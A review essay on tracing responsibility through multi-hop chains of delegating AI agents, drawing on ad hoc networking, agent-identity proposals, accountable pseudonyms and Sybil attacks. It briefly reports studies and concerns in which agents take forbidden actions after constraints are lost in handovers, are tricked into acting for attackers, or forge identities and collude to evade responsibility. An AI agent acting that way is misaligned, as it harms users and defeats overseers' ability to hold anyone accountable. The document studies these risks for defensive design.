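# Attributing responsibility in multi-hop chains of delegating AI agents

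## Chains of delegating agents and networks of relaying nodes

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions on someone's behalf. An agent with a task to do often hands part of it to another agent, which may hand part of it to a third. If the result is wrong, someone has to work out where it went wrong and who should put it right. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give an everyday case. A user asks their agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts the agent of a booking agency, which in turn contacts the agent of an airline. The user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. To claim a refund, the user has to know which of the three agents was at fault, and ordinary logs do not settle it. (The text is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force,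 or IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It is a proposal by two individuals and has no formal standing.)

The user is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and also the *origin*, because the user's request started the chain. The booking agency and the airline are *operators* because they run agents, here on behalf of someone else's customer. The whole sequence from the user to the ticket is a *delegation chain*, and each handover in it is a *hop*. The agency's agent is a *relay*, since it receives a task and passes it on, and the airline's agent is the *final node*, since it carries out the action with an outside effect. *Attribution* means establishing from evidence which party authorised or performed an action. *Answerability* means being the party that must explain, repair or pay. The party that performed an action may not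 be the one answerable for it. If the agency's agent dropped the word "cheap", the airline's agent issued the wrong ticket but did what it was told, and whether the agency owes the user money depends on contracts and law as much as on logs.

Parts of the example already exist. In November 2026 Mastercard and three travel and payment companies announced a live transaction in which an AI agent searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a flight, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). The user approved the itinerary and price beforehand, and the payment would have stopped if the transaction had not matched that approval. The demonstration used a single agent on top of existing booking systems, and the public cannot use it yet. Campbell's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* (2026) reports that United Airlines, meanwhile, began restricting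 AI agents from booking its flights, citing security risks and possible breaches of US transport rules.

### What agents do and why they delegate

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, defines an agent by a loop in which a language model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. Software around the model turns its outputs into actions, such as a fare search or a payment, and feeds the results back in. An agent that finds no cheap fare for Friday can therefore try Saturday without further instructions.

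An agent delegates when a task is too large for it or needs something it lacks. The user's agent cannot issue airline tickets, so it must eventually involve a party that can. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe how an agent splits a complex goal into manageable pieces and matches each piece to whoever is capable of it. They stress that each handover assigns authority and responsibility as well as work. They worry that current models comply with any request that doesn't break a firm safety rule, so each agent in a long chain acts as an "unthinking router" and passes a small misunderstanding all the way down. Such rules would not have stopped the business-class booking, because it broke none of them.

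Sources differ on how common such chains are. Reid and colleagues consulted representatives of online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups and found that, as of mid-2026, organisations rarely connect agents to one another by design. The main exception was in programming, where one agent starts several workers to handle sub-tasks in parallel. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) suggests wider use. The foundation hosts Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol by which an agent publishes a description of what it can do, so that agents from other vendors can find it and delegate to it without a person arranging the handover. A2A reached its first stable version in March 2026, and the foundation lists production uses in finance, supply chains and mobile phones. However, this is promotional material, and its most concrete example, a phone assistant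 that passes a request to an app's agent, is one hop long. Engineers are still mostly preparing for chains of three or more agents across company boundaries.

A2A does change who can be in a chain. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) describes an open network in which agents from different organisations discover, delegate to and pay one another without prior trust. In this network, one agent's output becomes another's instruction or its grounds for a payment.

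### How the link to the user gets lost

Engineers have standard tools for tying an action to the person behind it. A *hash* is a short value computed from data. Any change to the data in practice changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct two inputs with the same hash. A *digital signature* is a value computed from data with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that data. An *access token* is a credential that a program shows to a service to prove that it has permission for something.

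Hashes and signatures together make records hard to falsify. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a log of agents' actions in which the hash of each new entry is combined with the hash of everything before it. Once the latest combined hash is public, nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed without forging a signature or finding two inputs with the same hash.

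Such a log can preserve only the evidence that agents pass along, which at present is often very little. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly explains why, though its author is developing a token format meant to close the gap and so has a stake in the diagnosis. The usual permission system on the web assumes that a person clicks "Allow" and a single program then receives a token with limited permissions. If that program delegates to a second agent, which starts a third, and the original token is forwarded each time, the third agent holds every permission the user gave the first, including ones it has no use for. If the token is not forwarded, nothing links the third agent's actions to the user. The logs show that one service called another, but not that anyone authorised the handover, and where several agents share one account, their entries look the same.

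In the flight example, the airline probably sees a valid request from a booking agency it already does business with. It can check that the request came from the agency, but it has no evidence of whether any traveller asked for business class.

Some of this ignorance is good security practice. In the same article's example, a payer instructs a bookkeeping agent, which instructs a banking agent. Only the banking agent can move money, and it only needs to know that the request came from an authorised bookkeeper. Keeping powers and knowledge this narrow limits the damage any one agent can do. But the final node can then identify only the agent one hop back, so a record that traces the payment back to the payer requires an additional mechanism.

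### Mobile ad hoc networks

Wireless engineers had faced a similar arrangement much earlier. A mobile ad hoc network is a group of wireless devices that carry one another's messages without cell towers, fixed routers or other central infrastructure. Corson and Macker (1999) set out the characteristics of these networks in a memo for the IETF, *Mobile Ad hoc Networking (MANET)*. Each node can be both a host, which sends and receives its own messages, and a router, which forwards other nodes' messages. The idea goes back to military packet radio in the 1970s and 1980s. Corson and Macker also mention fire and rescue work, where a network has to be set up quickly and existing infrastructure may have been destroyed.

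When a rescue worker's handset is too far from a colleague's for a direct radio link, other handsets can relay the message. The sending handset breaks it into *packets*, small blocks of data, each with a header that carries the addresses of sender and destination. Each handset along the way reads the header and transmits the packet to the next, until it reaches the colleague. The devices keep moving, joining, leaving or switching themselves off to save power, so a route that worked a minute ago may be gone, and the network has to find another.

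Because control is spread over all the nodes, no single breakdown brings the network down, but every packet passes through devices that the sender does not control and may know nothing about. Corson and Macker warned that without suitable protection it may be relatively simple to listen in on traffic, replay old transmissions, manipulate headers or redirect messages. They also listed spoofing, in which one device poses as another, among the threats. Forwarding also uses battery power and bandwidth, which are scarce, so a device's owner benefits if the device drops other people's packets while still sending its own.

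### The comparison and its earlier uses

The parallel with delegating agents is easy to draw.

| Ad hoc network | Delegating agents | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Agent | The agents of the user, the agency and the airline |
| Packet | Task | "Book a cheap flight" |
| Route | Delegation chain | User, user's agent, agency's agent, airline's agent |

In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (February 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues call the coordination of agents built on large language models (LLMs) "structurally isomorphic" to the operation of a dynamic ad hoc network, meaning that the parts of one correspond to the parts of the other and are related in the same way. They map agents to hosts, the natural-language messages between agents to packets, and the changing graph of which agents message each other to the network's topology.

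They wanted to coordinate a group of agents so that it could solve problems well without a central controller, even as members join, leave or misbehave. They borrowed from ad hoc networks the *watchdog*, a component that a node uses to check on its neighbours. They tested the system on benchmark questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, where a wrong answer lowers accuracy but has no outside effect, such as the purchase of an unwanted ticket. Messages in their system go to whichever agents have declared a matching interest, so their topology is broader than the delegation chain in the table, which runs from a principal to an outside effect. The mapping is good evidence that the two kinds of system have a similar structure, but it leaves open whether methods for assigning blame also carry over.

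*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) treats agents as nodes in a peer-to-peer network. It notes that agents may forge identities or collude to evade responsibility, and looks for ways to bind each agent's code to a responsible user.

### Three differences that may break the comparison

**Agents rewrite what they pass on.** A network relay may update a packet's header, but it is supposed to deliver the contents unchanged. The recipient can therefore compare hashes, and a mismatch means an error or tampering. The booking agency's agent, however, has to turn "a cheap flight" into dates, fare classes and a query that the airline's system accepts. The user's signature does not cover the new text, and the change is not a sign of misconduct. Even when a message arrives intact, there is a question that does not arise for packets, which is how far the message should influence what the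 receiving agent does next. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) points out that wireless security can authenticate the sender and verify the message's integrity, but that this does not determine the answer.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often conditions are weakened or lost in handovers between model calls. In each of its 1,296 test episodes, all on synthetic office tasks, one model call identified a condition that blocked an action, such as a missing approval. A second wrote the handover note, and a third chose what to do using only that note and limited context. When the note carried the condition over directly, the condition always survived and no forbidden action followed. When the note had been through several simulated rounds of compression, 97.2% of the conditions were weakened or lost, and the last model call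 chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. In one illustration, the note still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality. The rounds were simulated within a single model response, so these are not failure rates for real chains between companies. In a separate comparison, light summarising weakened a quarter of the conditions and led to no forbidden actions. Even so, a word like "cheap" could easily change from a requirement to a preference before it reaches the airline.

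**Agents can be copied almost for free.** An agent is a running program, whereas a device in an ad hoc network is a physical object that somebody had to buy, even if it can broadcast under more than one name. Reid and colleagues note that one specification can run as many instances, each with its own context and each behaving as a distinct entity. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that some agents may exist only for the length of a sub-task. Shutting out a bad relay achieves little if its operator can immediately start an identical one under a new name. Copies also share flaws, so ten agents may agree because they all made the same mistake.

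**The parties that can compensate the user are usually outside the network of agents.** Corson and Macker expected ad hoc networks to carry only traffic that starts or ends at one of their own nodes, so a device's owner loses service if the other nodes stop forwarding its packets, and therefore has a reason to behave. In a delegation chain, the user comes before the first agent, and the companies that could refund the ticket are behind the agents that handled it. Reid and colleagues observe that agents' identities are transient and that dismissal or liability cannot deter an agent as it might an employee, so they want an identifiable party to answer for each agent. A network method that correctly identifies the faulty node would tell the user that the agency's agent was to blame, but getting a refund also requires linking that agent to a company that can pay.

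## What an agent's identity identifies

Suppose the airline's log in the flight example reads "booked by TravelBot-7". That label might refer to a language model that thousands of companies use, a product that the agency bought, one run of that product, the agency itself, or the traveller. Engineers have not always distinguished between these. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that at an IETF meeting in San Francisco, people working on the web's permission standards were still discussing the difference between a piece of software and one running instance of it.

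| What the ID names | In the flight example | Useful for | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model behind the agency's agent | Looking up known flaws | Which company was using it |
| Software product | The agency's agent, with its instructions and tools | Recalling or blocking a faulty version | Which run made the booking |
| Running instance | The run that handled this booking | Finding the right log | Who ran it |
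| Operator | The booking agency | Complaints and refunds | Whether the traveller asked for business class |
| Principal | The traveller | Checking that someone wanted the booking | Which software made the mistake |

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) make a similar division in *AI Identity* and argue that conflating the levels leads to mismatched solutions. In practice, many organisations identify agents at none of the software levels. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, a simple kind of access token, so a service's log cannot show which agent acted.

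### Identifier, credential and authority

An *identifier* is a string that refers to something, such as "TravelBot-7". A *credential* is data that lets its holder prove an identity or a permission. *Authority* is what the holder is allowed to do. People often expect one of these to serve the purpose of another.

A program can put an AI system's name in its requests, but Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that any attacker can send the same name. The name is an identifier without a credential to prove it. Even a credential may prove identity without conferring any authority. Montenegro and Castelluccia (2002) made this point in *Statistically Unique and Cryptographically Verifiable (SUCV) Identifiers and Addresses* about devices that move between networks and ask others to redirect their traffic. Many networks assign addresses only temporarily. If a laptop's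 address expires and is reassigned to another machine, the laptop may still be able to prove which laptop it is, but it has no right to redirect messages now meant for the other machine.

Flanagan applies the distinction to agents. Knowing which software is making a request reveals very little about whether a service should allow it. An agent can also show that it has authority to do something without revealing who gave it that authority, much as a train ticket entitles its holder to a seat without naming the buyer.

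### Copies, replacements and short-lived agents

When an agent is copied a thousand times, data-centre software can give each copy its own short-lived certificate. Otsuka and colleagues write that this "authenticates the container and not the content". The certificate proves that a known process is running, but not what the process will do next. The copies have a thousand instance identities but share one product identity and one operator. An engineer looking for a bug needs to identify the instance, while a customer who wants a refund only needs to identify the operator. *Architecture for Human-Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (Beyer, 2026), an individual's Internet-Draft, allows one agent identity to have many instances, provided that a delegation chain connects each instance to a responsible human.

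Some legal scholars think this will not be enough. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The copies consult other companies' agents, and months later the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the original and its copies are one actor or eighteen. The number does not matter for what they call *thin* identity, which ties each action to a human principal, as long as every copy can be traced to the right person. They argue that the law will also need *thick* identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. People cannot foresee or supervise every decision their agents make, they say, so the law will sometimes have to penalise the agent itself, and a penalty will not deter if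 it falls on the wrong agent.

Their solution is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, so there would be no need to count processes. They expect that AI managers would share the certificate only with systems that have the same goals, since the company could lose its money and computing power through a mistake. Nobody has yet run such a company to test this prediction. Thin identity is enough for the flight refund.

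An agent's underlying model can change while its name stays the same. Chan and colleagues suggest a two-part identifier, with one part for the system and one for the instance. The system part would change whenever the underlying model changes. Documentation is harder to keep current. In April 2024, they observed that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system's properties.

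Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, describe a dishonest operator who registers a valid identifier, earns a good reputation with one model and then quietly substitutes another. They propose including a hash of the model in the agent's identity and monitoring whether the agent's behaviour stays consistent with it. But a hash helps only if the other party can tell which model produced an answer. Their design leaves out the specialised hardware that might attest to this, so it relies mainly on the behavioural check. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, so a change in behaviour is weak evidence of a swap. *AgentDID* (2026) instead tests the agent at the moment of the request by requiring it to answer a challenge about its current state.

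A sub-agent that exists for ten seconds will be gone before anyone complains, so its ID is useful only if it leads to something that lasts longer. Chan and colleagues propose linking each sub-agent's ID to the ID of the agent that created it. In their example, a user's agent starts several sub-agents, possibly through different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores an ID with each call, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that investigators could often trace internet addresses instead, so the IDs might only save time. A user could also break the link by copying one agent's inputs into a new agent by hand.

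*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system that lets sub-agents sign with their parent agent's key. The sub-agents need no registration of their own, but nobody can tell their signatures from the parent's. The evidence therefore identifies the right household or company, but not the sub-agent that made the error.

### Identity by position in a workflow

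In many agent systems, a coordinating program sends each step of a task to a slot, such as "fare search", and accepts the answer from whichever process fills that slot. If a step fails and the coordinator retries it, a different process may answer.

In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) examined 147 recorded runs of agent systems on two benchmarks, one of research-style questions and one of software repairs. In 77 runs (52.4%), they found that the system inferred identity from position in the workflow without checking a credential. In 45 runs, an agent repeated a failed tool call without verifying that the new call had reached the same endpoint. Nobody was attacking these systems, so the figures count missing checks, not impostors. Systems inferred identity from position most often in the software repairs (83.9% of runs), where only one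 agent was at work. The unidentified party in those runs must have been a tool or service, so the overall figure does not measure how often one agent takes another's place.

The missing check matters for attribution even when everyone is honest. Suppose the agency's usual fare supplier fails to respond and a backup supplier returns the business-class fare. If the log records only "fare search", the agency cannot tell which supplier to complain to. A system can avoid this by requiring a credential with every answer, including answers to retries, and storing that credential with the result.

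### How ad hoc networks named their nodes

Ad hoc networks had a simpler naming problem because a node was normally one physical device. Engineers solved it mainly in two ways, with certificates from an authority or with addresses that a device derives from its own key.

*A Distributed Trust Management Framework for Detecting Malicious Packet Dropping Nodes* (2010) uses the certificate approach. Each node generates a public and a private key before it joins, and an authority signs a certificate that links the public key to an identifier for the device. The authority also ties the certificate to a physical attribute, such as a serial number or hardware address, to stop the same device from getting a second certificate. This assumes that the device cannot forge the attribute, but *Observation-based Cooperation Enforcement in Ad Hoc Networks* had already warned that hardware addresses are easy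 to fake.

The nodes also need an authority that all of them accept. Zhou and Haas, in *Securing Ad Hoc Networks*, divided the authority's signing power among several servers, so that an attacker would have to compromise a certain number of them to misuse it. But someone still has to set up the servers and decide who gets a certificate. Srivatsa, Agrawal and Balfe (2008), in *Bootstrapping Coalition MANETs*, concluded that when several organisations form a network in an emergency, it is hard to verify who a newcomer is without a common authority. They suggested recognising each device by physical quirks of its radio, such as its antenna's characteristics. A software agent can't be recognised this way, because a copy of it is identical to the original.

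Self-certifying addresses avoid the need for an authority. Montenegro and Castelluccia proposed one version, and Aura (2005), in *Cryptographically Generated Addresses (CGA)*, specified a similar one as an internet standard. It works as follows:

1. A device generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. It hashes the public key together with a few other values, including a random number, and uses 64 bits of the result as the second half of its 128-bit internet address.
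3. When it sends a message, it signs the message with the private key and attaches the public key and the other values.
4. The receiver repeats the hash, compares the result with the address and checks the signature.

To use someone else's address, an impostor must find a key whose hash matches it. Receivers ignore five of the 64 bits, so this takes about 2<sup>59</sup> attempts. Because 64 bits is short for a hash, Aura added a security level *s* between 0 and 7. The address's owner must find a random number for which a second hash begins with 16*s* zeros, which takes about 2<sup>16*s*</sup> attempts. An impostor must meet this condition and also match the address, which takes about 2<sup>59+16*s*</sup> attempts. At level 1, the owner makes about 65,000 attempts and the impostor about 2<sup>75</sup>, while a receiver computes at most two hashes.

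The scheme stops people from stealing addresses, but as Aura stresses, anyone can create a new one. If an airline receives two requests from the same self-certifying address, it knows that the same private key signed both, but not whether the key belongs to a travel agency or a fraudster, whether a thousand agents share it, or whether someone stole it between the two requests. In Montenegro and Castelluccia's design, when a device is too weak to do the calculations, a more powerful machine on its home network generates the keys and signs on its behalf. The signature is valid even though the device never held the private key.

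Agents can now have a *decentralised identifier*, or DID, which is similar to these addresses. Its owner creates it from a public key and controls it with the private key. Ramil and colleagues argue that a central registrar is a poor fit for agents that operators copy and retire at machine speed, across platforms that don't trust one another, but they also assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers at negligible cost. A DID can be traced to a travel agency only if someone who has checked the agency's papers signs a statement that the key belongs to it, which again requires an authority that both sides accept.

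### Proposals for agent IDs

In January 2024, *Visibility into AI Agents* proposed identifiers that would show whether an agent was involved in an interaction and, if so, which one. The identifiers would also link the agent's actions to its user, its developer and its deployer, the company that runs the AI system for users. Chan and colleagues developed the idea later that year. Their ID contains an identifier and *attributes*, meaning any information about the instance that might be useful to others. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's maintenance and incident records. As a start, they suggest that deployers include a description of the system, a database of incidents involving it, and the IDs of the agents that created the instance or that it created.

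The ID is reliable only if nobody altered it in transit, it comes from its claimed author, and it belongs to the instance that presents it. Existing encryption and signature methods can address all three conditions. The recipient must also trust the author, an issue Chan and colleagues leave aside. They warn that people who rely too heavily on IDs may accuse innocent users after someone else misuses an ID, and they recommend only limited experiments. IDs seem most justified to them where an agent moves large sums of money or contacts people, and they think agents without IDs should still be able to use services.

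*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) builds on the proposal but reduces the minimum content of an ID to a unique identifier for an instance. A service could use this identifier to restrict one harmful agent without affecting others. The paper adds that attackers could steal IDs or trick an agent into acting for them. When an agent is tricked, its ID still correctly identifies it, but someone other than the principal is directing it.

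Later work has mostly tried to bind the identifier to something more reliable. *AgentDID* combines self-managed identifiers with checks on an agent's current state. Ramil and colleagues add the model and a human owner, and Beyer adds a chain of permissions, though his draft expired in October 2026. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the main standards and found none that covers an agent's identity from creation to retirement. They found that methods for authenticating a running program were the most mature, and that nothing adequately handled delegation over several hops.

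### The argument for identifying every agent

He and colleagues report that leading vendors of identity software treat "no anonymous agents" as a baseline requirement. The reasoning behind such a rule can be set out in four premises:

1. When an agent causes harm, some person or organisation should answer for it.
2. This requires evidence that connects the action to an agent, and the agent to that person or organisation.
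3. Someone must create the connection beforehand, because the agent may be gone by the time anyone investigates.
4. The connection must be visible to every party that deals with the agent.

It would follow that every agent has to be identified to every counterparty.

Few people dispute that someone should answer for harm, but they disagree about who. He and colleagues argue that monitoring, reputation and preventive controls are all useful, but that none of them gives an injured party someone to sue. A name does not always lead to the responsible party either, they add, because a "straw principal" may have lent their name to someone else. There is also a good case for linking agents to the people responsible for them in advance, since, as Arbel and colleagues point out, anyone who uses agents risks liability and so has some reason to prefer that their agents' actions be hard to trace.

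The premise about visibility does not follow from the others. An injured party needs a way to reach the responsible person after something has gone wrong, but this does not require every shop, search service and relay to know that person's name beforehand. Flanagan distinguishes authority from identity. If a service only needs to check whether an agent may spend €300 on a flight, proof of that permission is enough. The airline eventually needs the passenger's name for the ticket, but the ten fare-comparison services the agent consulted first do not need it.

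Identifying agents can also compromise their users' privacy. Flanagan imagines a traveller who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. These instructions reveal much more than visits to airline websites would. She is particularly concerned about identifiers that let different services combine their information about one person, even if each service saw only a piece of software's identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) makes the same objection to audit trails, since the traceability that auditors need can also produce a detailed profile of the user. Chan and colleagues compare the risk to that of cookies, the small files that let companies follow people across websites.

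Defenders of shared identifiers can reply that they help services stop a malfunctioning agent. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, an agent malfunctions and floods several websites with bad requests. Any one site can block it, but only an identifier that all of them recognise lets them report the same agent to its deployer, who can shut it down. A different identifier for each site would protect the user's privacy but hide that the sites have the same problem. This benefit therefore requires some ability to link an agent's activities, and the practical choice is who should have that ability and for which actions.

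### Accountable pseudonyms

A pseudonym is an identifier that doesn't reveal its holder's name. It is *accountable* if someone can still discover the name when there is good cause. Martucci argued in a thesis on ad hoc networks that reliable anonymity in them requires trusted, unique and persistent identifiers, because the network must also remain secure. Such identifiers are compatible with anonymity because a device can be anonymous to its neighbours while an authority knows which device it is. Cryptographers and governments have developed several such arrangements.

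**Group signatures.** Suppose an industry body wants airlines to accept bookings from any accredited agency without learning which agency is asking. The body checks each agency and gives it its own secret signing key. All these keys match a single public key. When an agency's agent signs a booking, the airline can use the public key to confirm that some accredited agency signed, but it can't tell which one or whether two bookings came from the same agency. If a booking is fraudulent, an "opener" with a special key can identify the agency that signed it.

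The airline has to trust the body to accredit only real agencies, and the agencies have to trust the opener not to identify them without cause. Anyone who steals the opener's key can trace every signature they have collected, including old ones. The signatures also give agencies little anonymity in a small group, since an airline can easily guess between two agencies.

A stricter version divides the opener's key among *n* parties, at least *k* of whom must cooperate to open a signature. He and his colleagues acknowledge that this resists abuse better than the system they describe. But if too many of the parties are unavailable, a legitimate investigation fails. They also expect that a government would appoint the parties in practice, which would make the parties' independence a political matter.

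**Escrowed identity.** In this approach, a third party stores the connection between pseudonym and name and releases it only under set conditions. The Chinese system divides the connection between two government bodies:

1. The user proves their identity once to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which includes a facial check.
2. The service sends a reference number to the State Information Center, a separate public body, without the user's name.
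3. For each new agent, the user registers the agent's public key with the Center. The Center issues a credential confirming that a verified person is behind the agent. It contains neither the name nor the reference number.
4. When a service requires accountability, the agent uses the credential to create a fresh proof for that request, and the service keeps the proof.
5. If there is a legal case, an authority orders the Center to hand over the reference number for the agent, and then orders the ministry to convert the number into a name.

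Neither body alone can identify the user, and the service never learns the name. Users have to trust the two bodies not to combine their records improperly, and the courts to prevent it. Nothing technical stops a state from identifying a user by compelling both bodies, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The Center can also see which agents belong to the same unnamed person. Each agent has a public address, so services that see the same address can match their records of that agent, which is the tracking Flanagan worries about. Registration is voluntary. The paper appeared before the system's planned launch in the third quarter of 2026 and has no data on its use. Several of the paper's authors work for bodies that help run the system.

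**Selective disclosure** lets the holder of a credential decide which facts in it to reveal. For example, an issuer signs a credential containing facts about the booking agency, such as its name, country, accreditation and spending limit. The agency's agent then shows the airline only the accreditation, with a cryptographic proof that it comes from a credential the issuer signed. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the agent can also show that a €300 booking is within the spending limit without revealing the limit.

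The airline has to trust the issuer to have checked the facts. Selective disclosure alone provides no way to find the agency later, and He and colleagues note that a user may choose to disclose nothing. They also doubt that users can manage these choices for agents that make thousands of decisions. Privacy can also fail, because in simpler versions the agent shows the same signature from the issuer every time, so two services can match it. Repeated exchanges about an agent's tasks and current state can also reveal how its user operates, even if no name appears, a problem that *AgentDID* leaves to future work.

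He and colleagues favour escrow where companies are the greater threat to users, and user-controlled disclosure where the state is. They advise against escrow altogether if courts cannot restrain the authority that opens the records. Even a sound escrow system may not help across borders. They argue that a country with strong legal protections should refuse tracing requests from a country without them unless the requests satisfy the first country's own procedures. An airline in one country could then hold valid proof that a verified person was behind a fraudulent booking and still be unable to find out who that person was.

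## One party behind many identities

In a *Sybil attack*, one party poses as many separate parties. Suppose the booking agency's agent asks three fare suppliers for quotes, and one company runs all three under different names. The agency believes it has compared three sellers, but all three quotes came from the same one. Each supplier may hold a valid key and sign every message correctly, but signatures can't show that two keys belong to different parties.

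Many ways of assigning blame depend on counting. A system may wait for several complaints before it blocks a node, take a vote among witnesses, or divide a loss among everyone in the chain. A party that can create identities at will can distort all of these.

### How many identities a party can sustain

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named the attack and worked out its basic theory. Douceur distinguishes an *entity*, such as one person's computer, from an *identity*, which is all that other nodes see of it. In his model, every honest entity presents one identity, while a dishonest one may present any number. All messages travel over a shared channel, so a receiver can't tell which machine sent them. The modeled network is otherwise easier to defend than a real one, since every message arrives and nobody can jam the channel. This makes his negative results stronger, because an attacker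 who succeeds there would also succeed in a network that is harder to defend.

Without a trusted authority, a node has two ways to find out whether two identities are separate. It can test them itself or rely on identities it has already accepted.

A node can test identities directly by requiring them to do something that one entity could not do alone. For example, it can send each identity a different computational puzzle with a time limit. The puzzles must be easy enough for the weakest honest node, so an attacker with ρ times that node's resources can solve ρ puzzles (rounded down) in the time allowed and present ρ identities. This limit holds only if the testing node tests every identity at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another on the same machine and present any number of identities. Storage is a partial exception, because the testing node can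 give each identity a large block of random data to keep and repeatedly request pieces of it. But honest nodes would then have to give up most of their storage to stay accepted.

Vouching has similar weaknesses. Suppose a node accepts any newcomer that *q* accepted identities vouch for. An attacker that controls *q* accepted identities can then use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. A group of *q* attackers can do this whatever their resources, and a smaller group of *f* attackers can do it if they have the combined resources of *q* + *f* of the weakest honest nodes. If the honest nodes run their tests at different times, even an attacker no stronger than the weakest of them can show a different identity to each group of *q* honest nodes, and each group vouches for the one it tested. With *C* honest nodes, the attacker gets *C*/*q* identities, rounded down.

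Take a network of 100 honest nodes and a company whose computer is 50 times as fast as the weakest of them.

- If a node tests all identities in the same minute, the company can present 50 identities, a third of the new total of 150.
- If the node tests newcomers as they arrive, the company can present any number.
- If five accepted identities can vouch for a newcomer, the company's 50 are more than enough to vouch for an unlimited number of others.
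- If the company has only a computer as slow as the weakest node's, but the honest nodes don't coordinate their tests, it can still get 100/5 = 20 identities accepted.

In the last case, each participant may control 20 identities, so a system designed to withstand misbehaviour by a third of its identities can withstand it from only one sixtieth of its participants.

A central certifier checks each entity once, by some means outside the network, and issues it one certificate. The limit on how many identities an attacker can hold then depends on how well the certifier checks, not on the attacker's computing power. Douceur points out that systems often rely on a certifier implicitly. One storage system named its nodes by a hash of their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisations that allocate addresses. A proposal to let computers change their addresses for privacy would have weakened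 that protection without any change to the storage system. A service that allows one agent account per phone number or payment card relies on phone companies and banks in the same way.

Someone could certify the identities of many agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that operate under agreed rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. Somebody can issue certificates in the first two settings, so Douceur's negative results apply mainly to the third. *Agentic Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of the third kind, where agents use self-certifying identifiers and a link to a user is optional. Wang and colleagues expect attackers to create Sybil identities there, and they rely on reputation, test tasks and, where the stakes are high, cryptographic evidence of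 what an agent did. Those checks may show that an agent performs well without showing that it is independent of other agents.

### Moltbook, and the difference between a fleet and an attack

In January 2026, the security company Wiz examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but its database listed about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 agents each. The site did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, so a short program could have created millions. It also did not check whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person with a script. Fortune (2026) reported that the site's own count passed 1.6 million within days.

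A few owners with huge fleets and thousands with one agent each could produce the same average, so it doesn't show how many agents a typical owner had. The 17,000 figure counts accounts, and someone with several email addresses could have opened more than one, so the number of people may have been lower still.

Moltbook also exposed the access keys of all its agents, which would have let an outsider post as any of them. *The Sybil Attack in Sensor Networks* (Newsome, Shi and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes Sybil attacks that use invented identities from those that use stolen ones. Moltbook was open to both. If an outsider had posted with stolen keys, even a perfect record of which owner registered which agent would have pointed to the wrong people.

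Having 88 agents becomes a Sybil attack only when someone relies on the agents being independent and they are not, for instance when they vote on a supplier's rating, each claim an offer limited to one per customer, or submit competing bids. A travel agency may run a thousand agents to serve a thousand customers, and an airline that knows they all belong to the agency loses nothing. The same fleet could still be deceptive in another transaction. On Moltbook, agents' profiles displayed their owners' Twitter handles, so a careful reader might have noticed that two agents had the same owner. But the advertised total was a count of agents, and many readers took it as the number of participants.

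Ramil and colleagues describe a "Sybil swarm" in which every identity is valid on its own. A service that checked each agent's credentials separately would miss the deception, unless the credentials also showed that one person was behind them all. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* mentions gaining influence and escaping punishment as reasons to run such a swarm. An operator trying to escape punishment may want a large fleet even where there is nothing to vote on.

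### Radios, movement and code

Sybil attacks are easier to detect in wireless networks because every identity has to transmit from some device in some place. Newsome and colleagues used this fact to design a test for networks of small sensors. A node assigns each of its *n* neighbours a separate radio channel, tells them all to transmit at once, and listens to one channel at random. A device with a single radio can transmit on only one channel, so its other identities stay silent. If *s* of the neighbours are fake, the node detects one with probability *s*/*n* in each round, and the chance that it detects none in *r* rounds is ((*n* − *s*)/*n*)<sup>*r*</sup>. With 15 neighbours, five of them fake, that chance is about 1.7% after ten rounds. The calculation assumes that each device has one radio, which can't use several channels at once. Newsome and colleagues warned that more flexible radios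 would require changes to the test.

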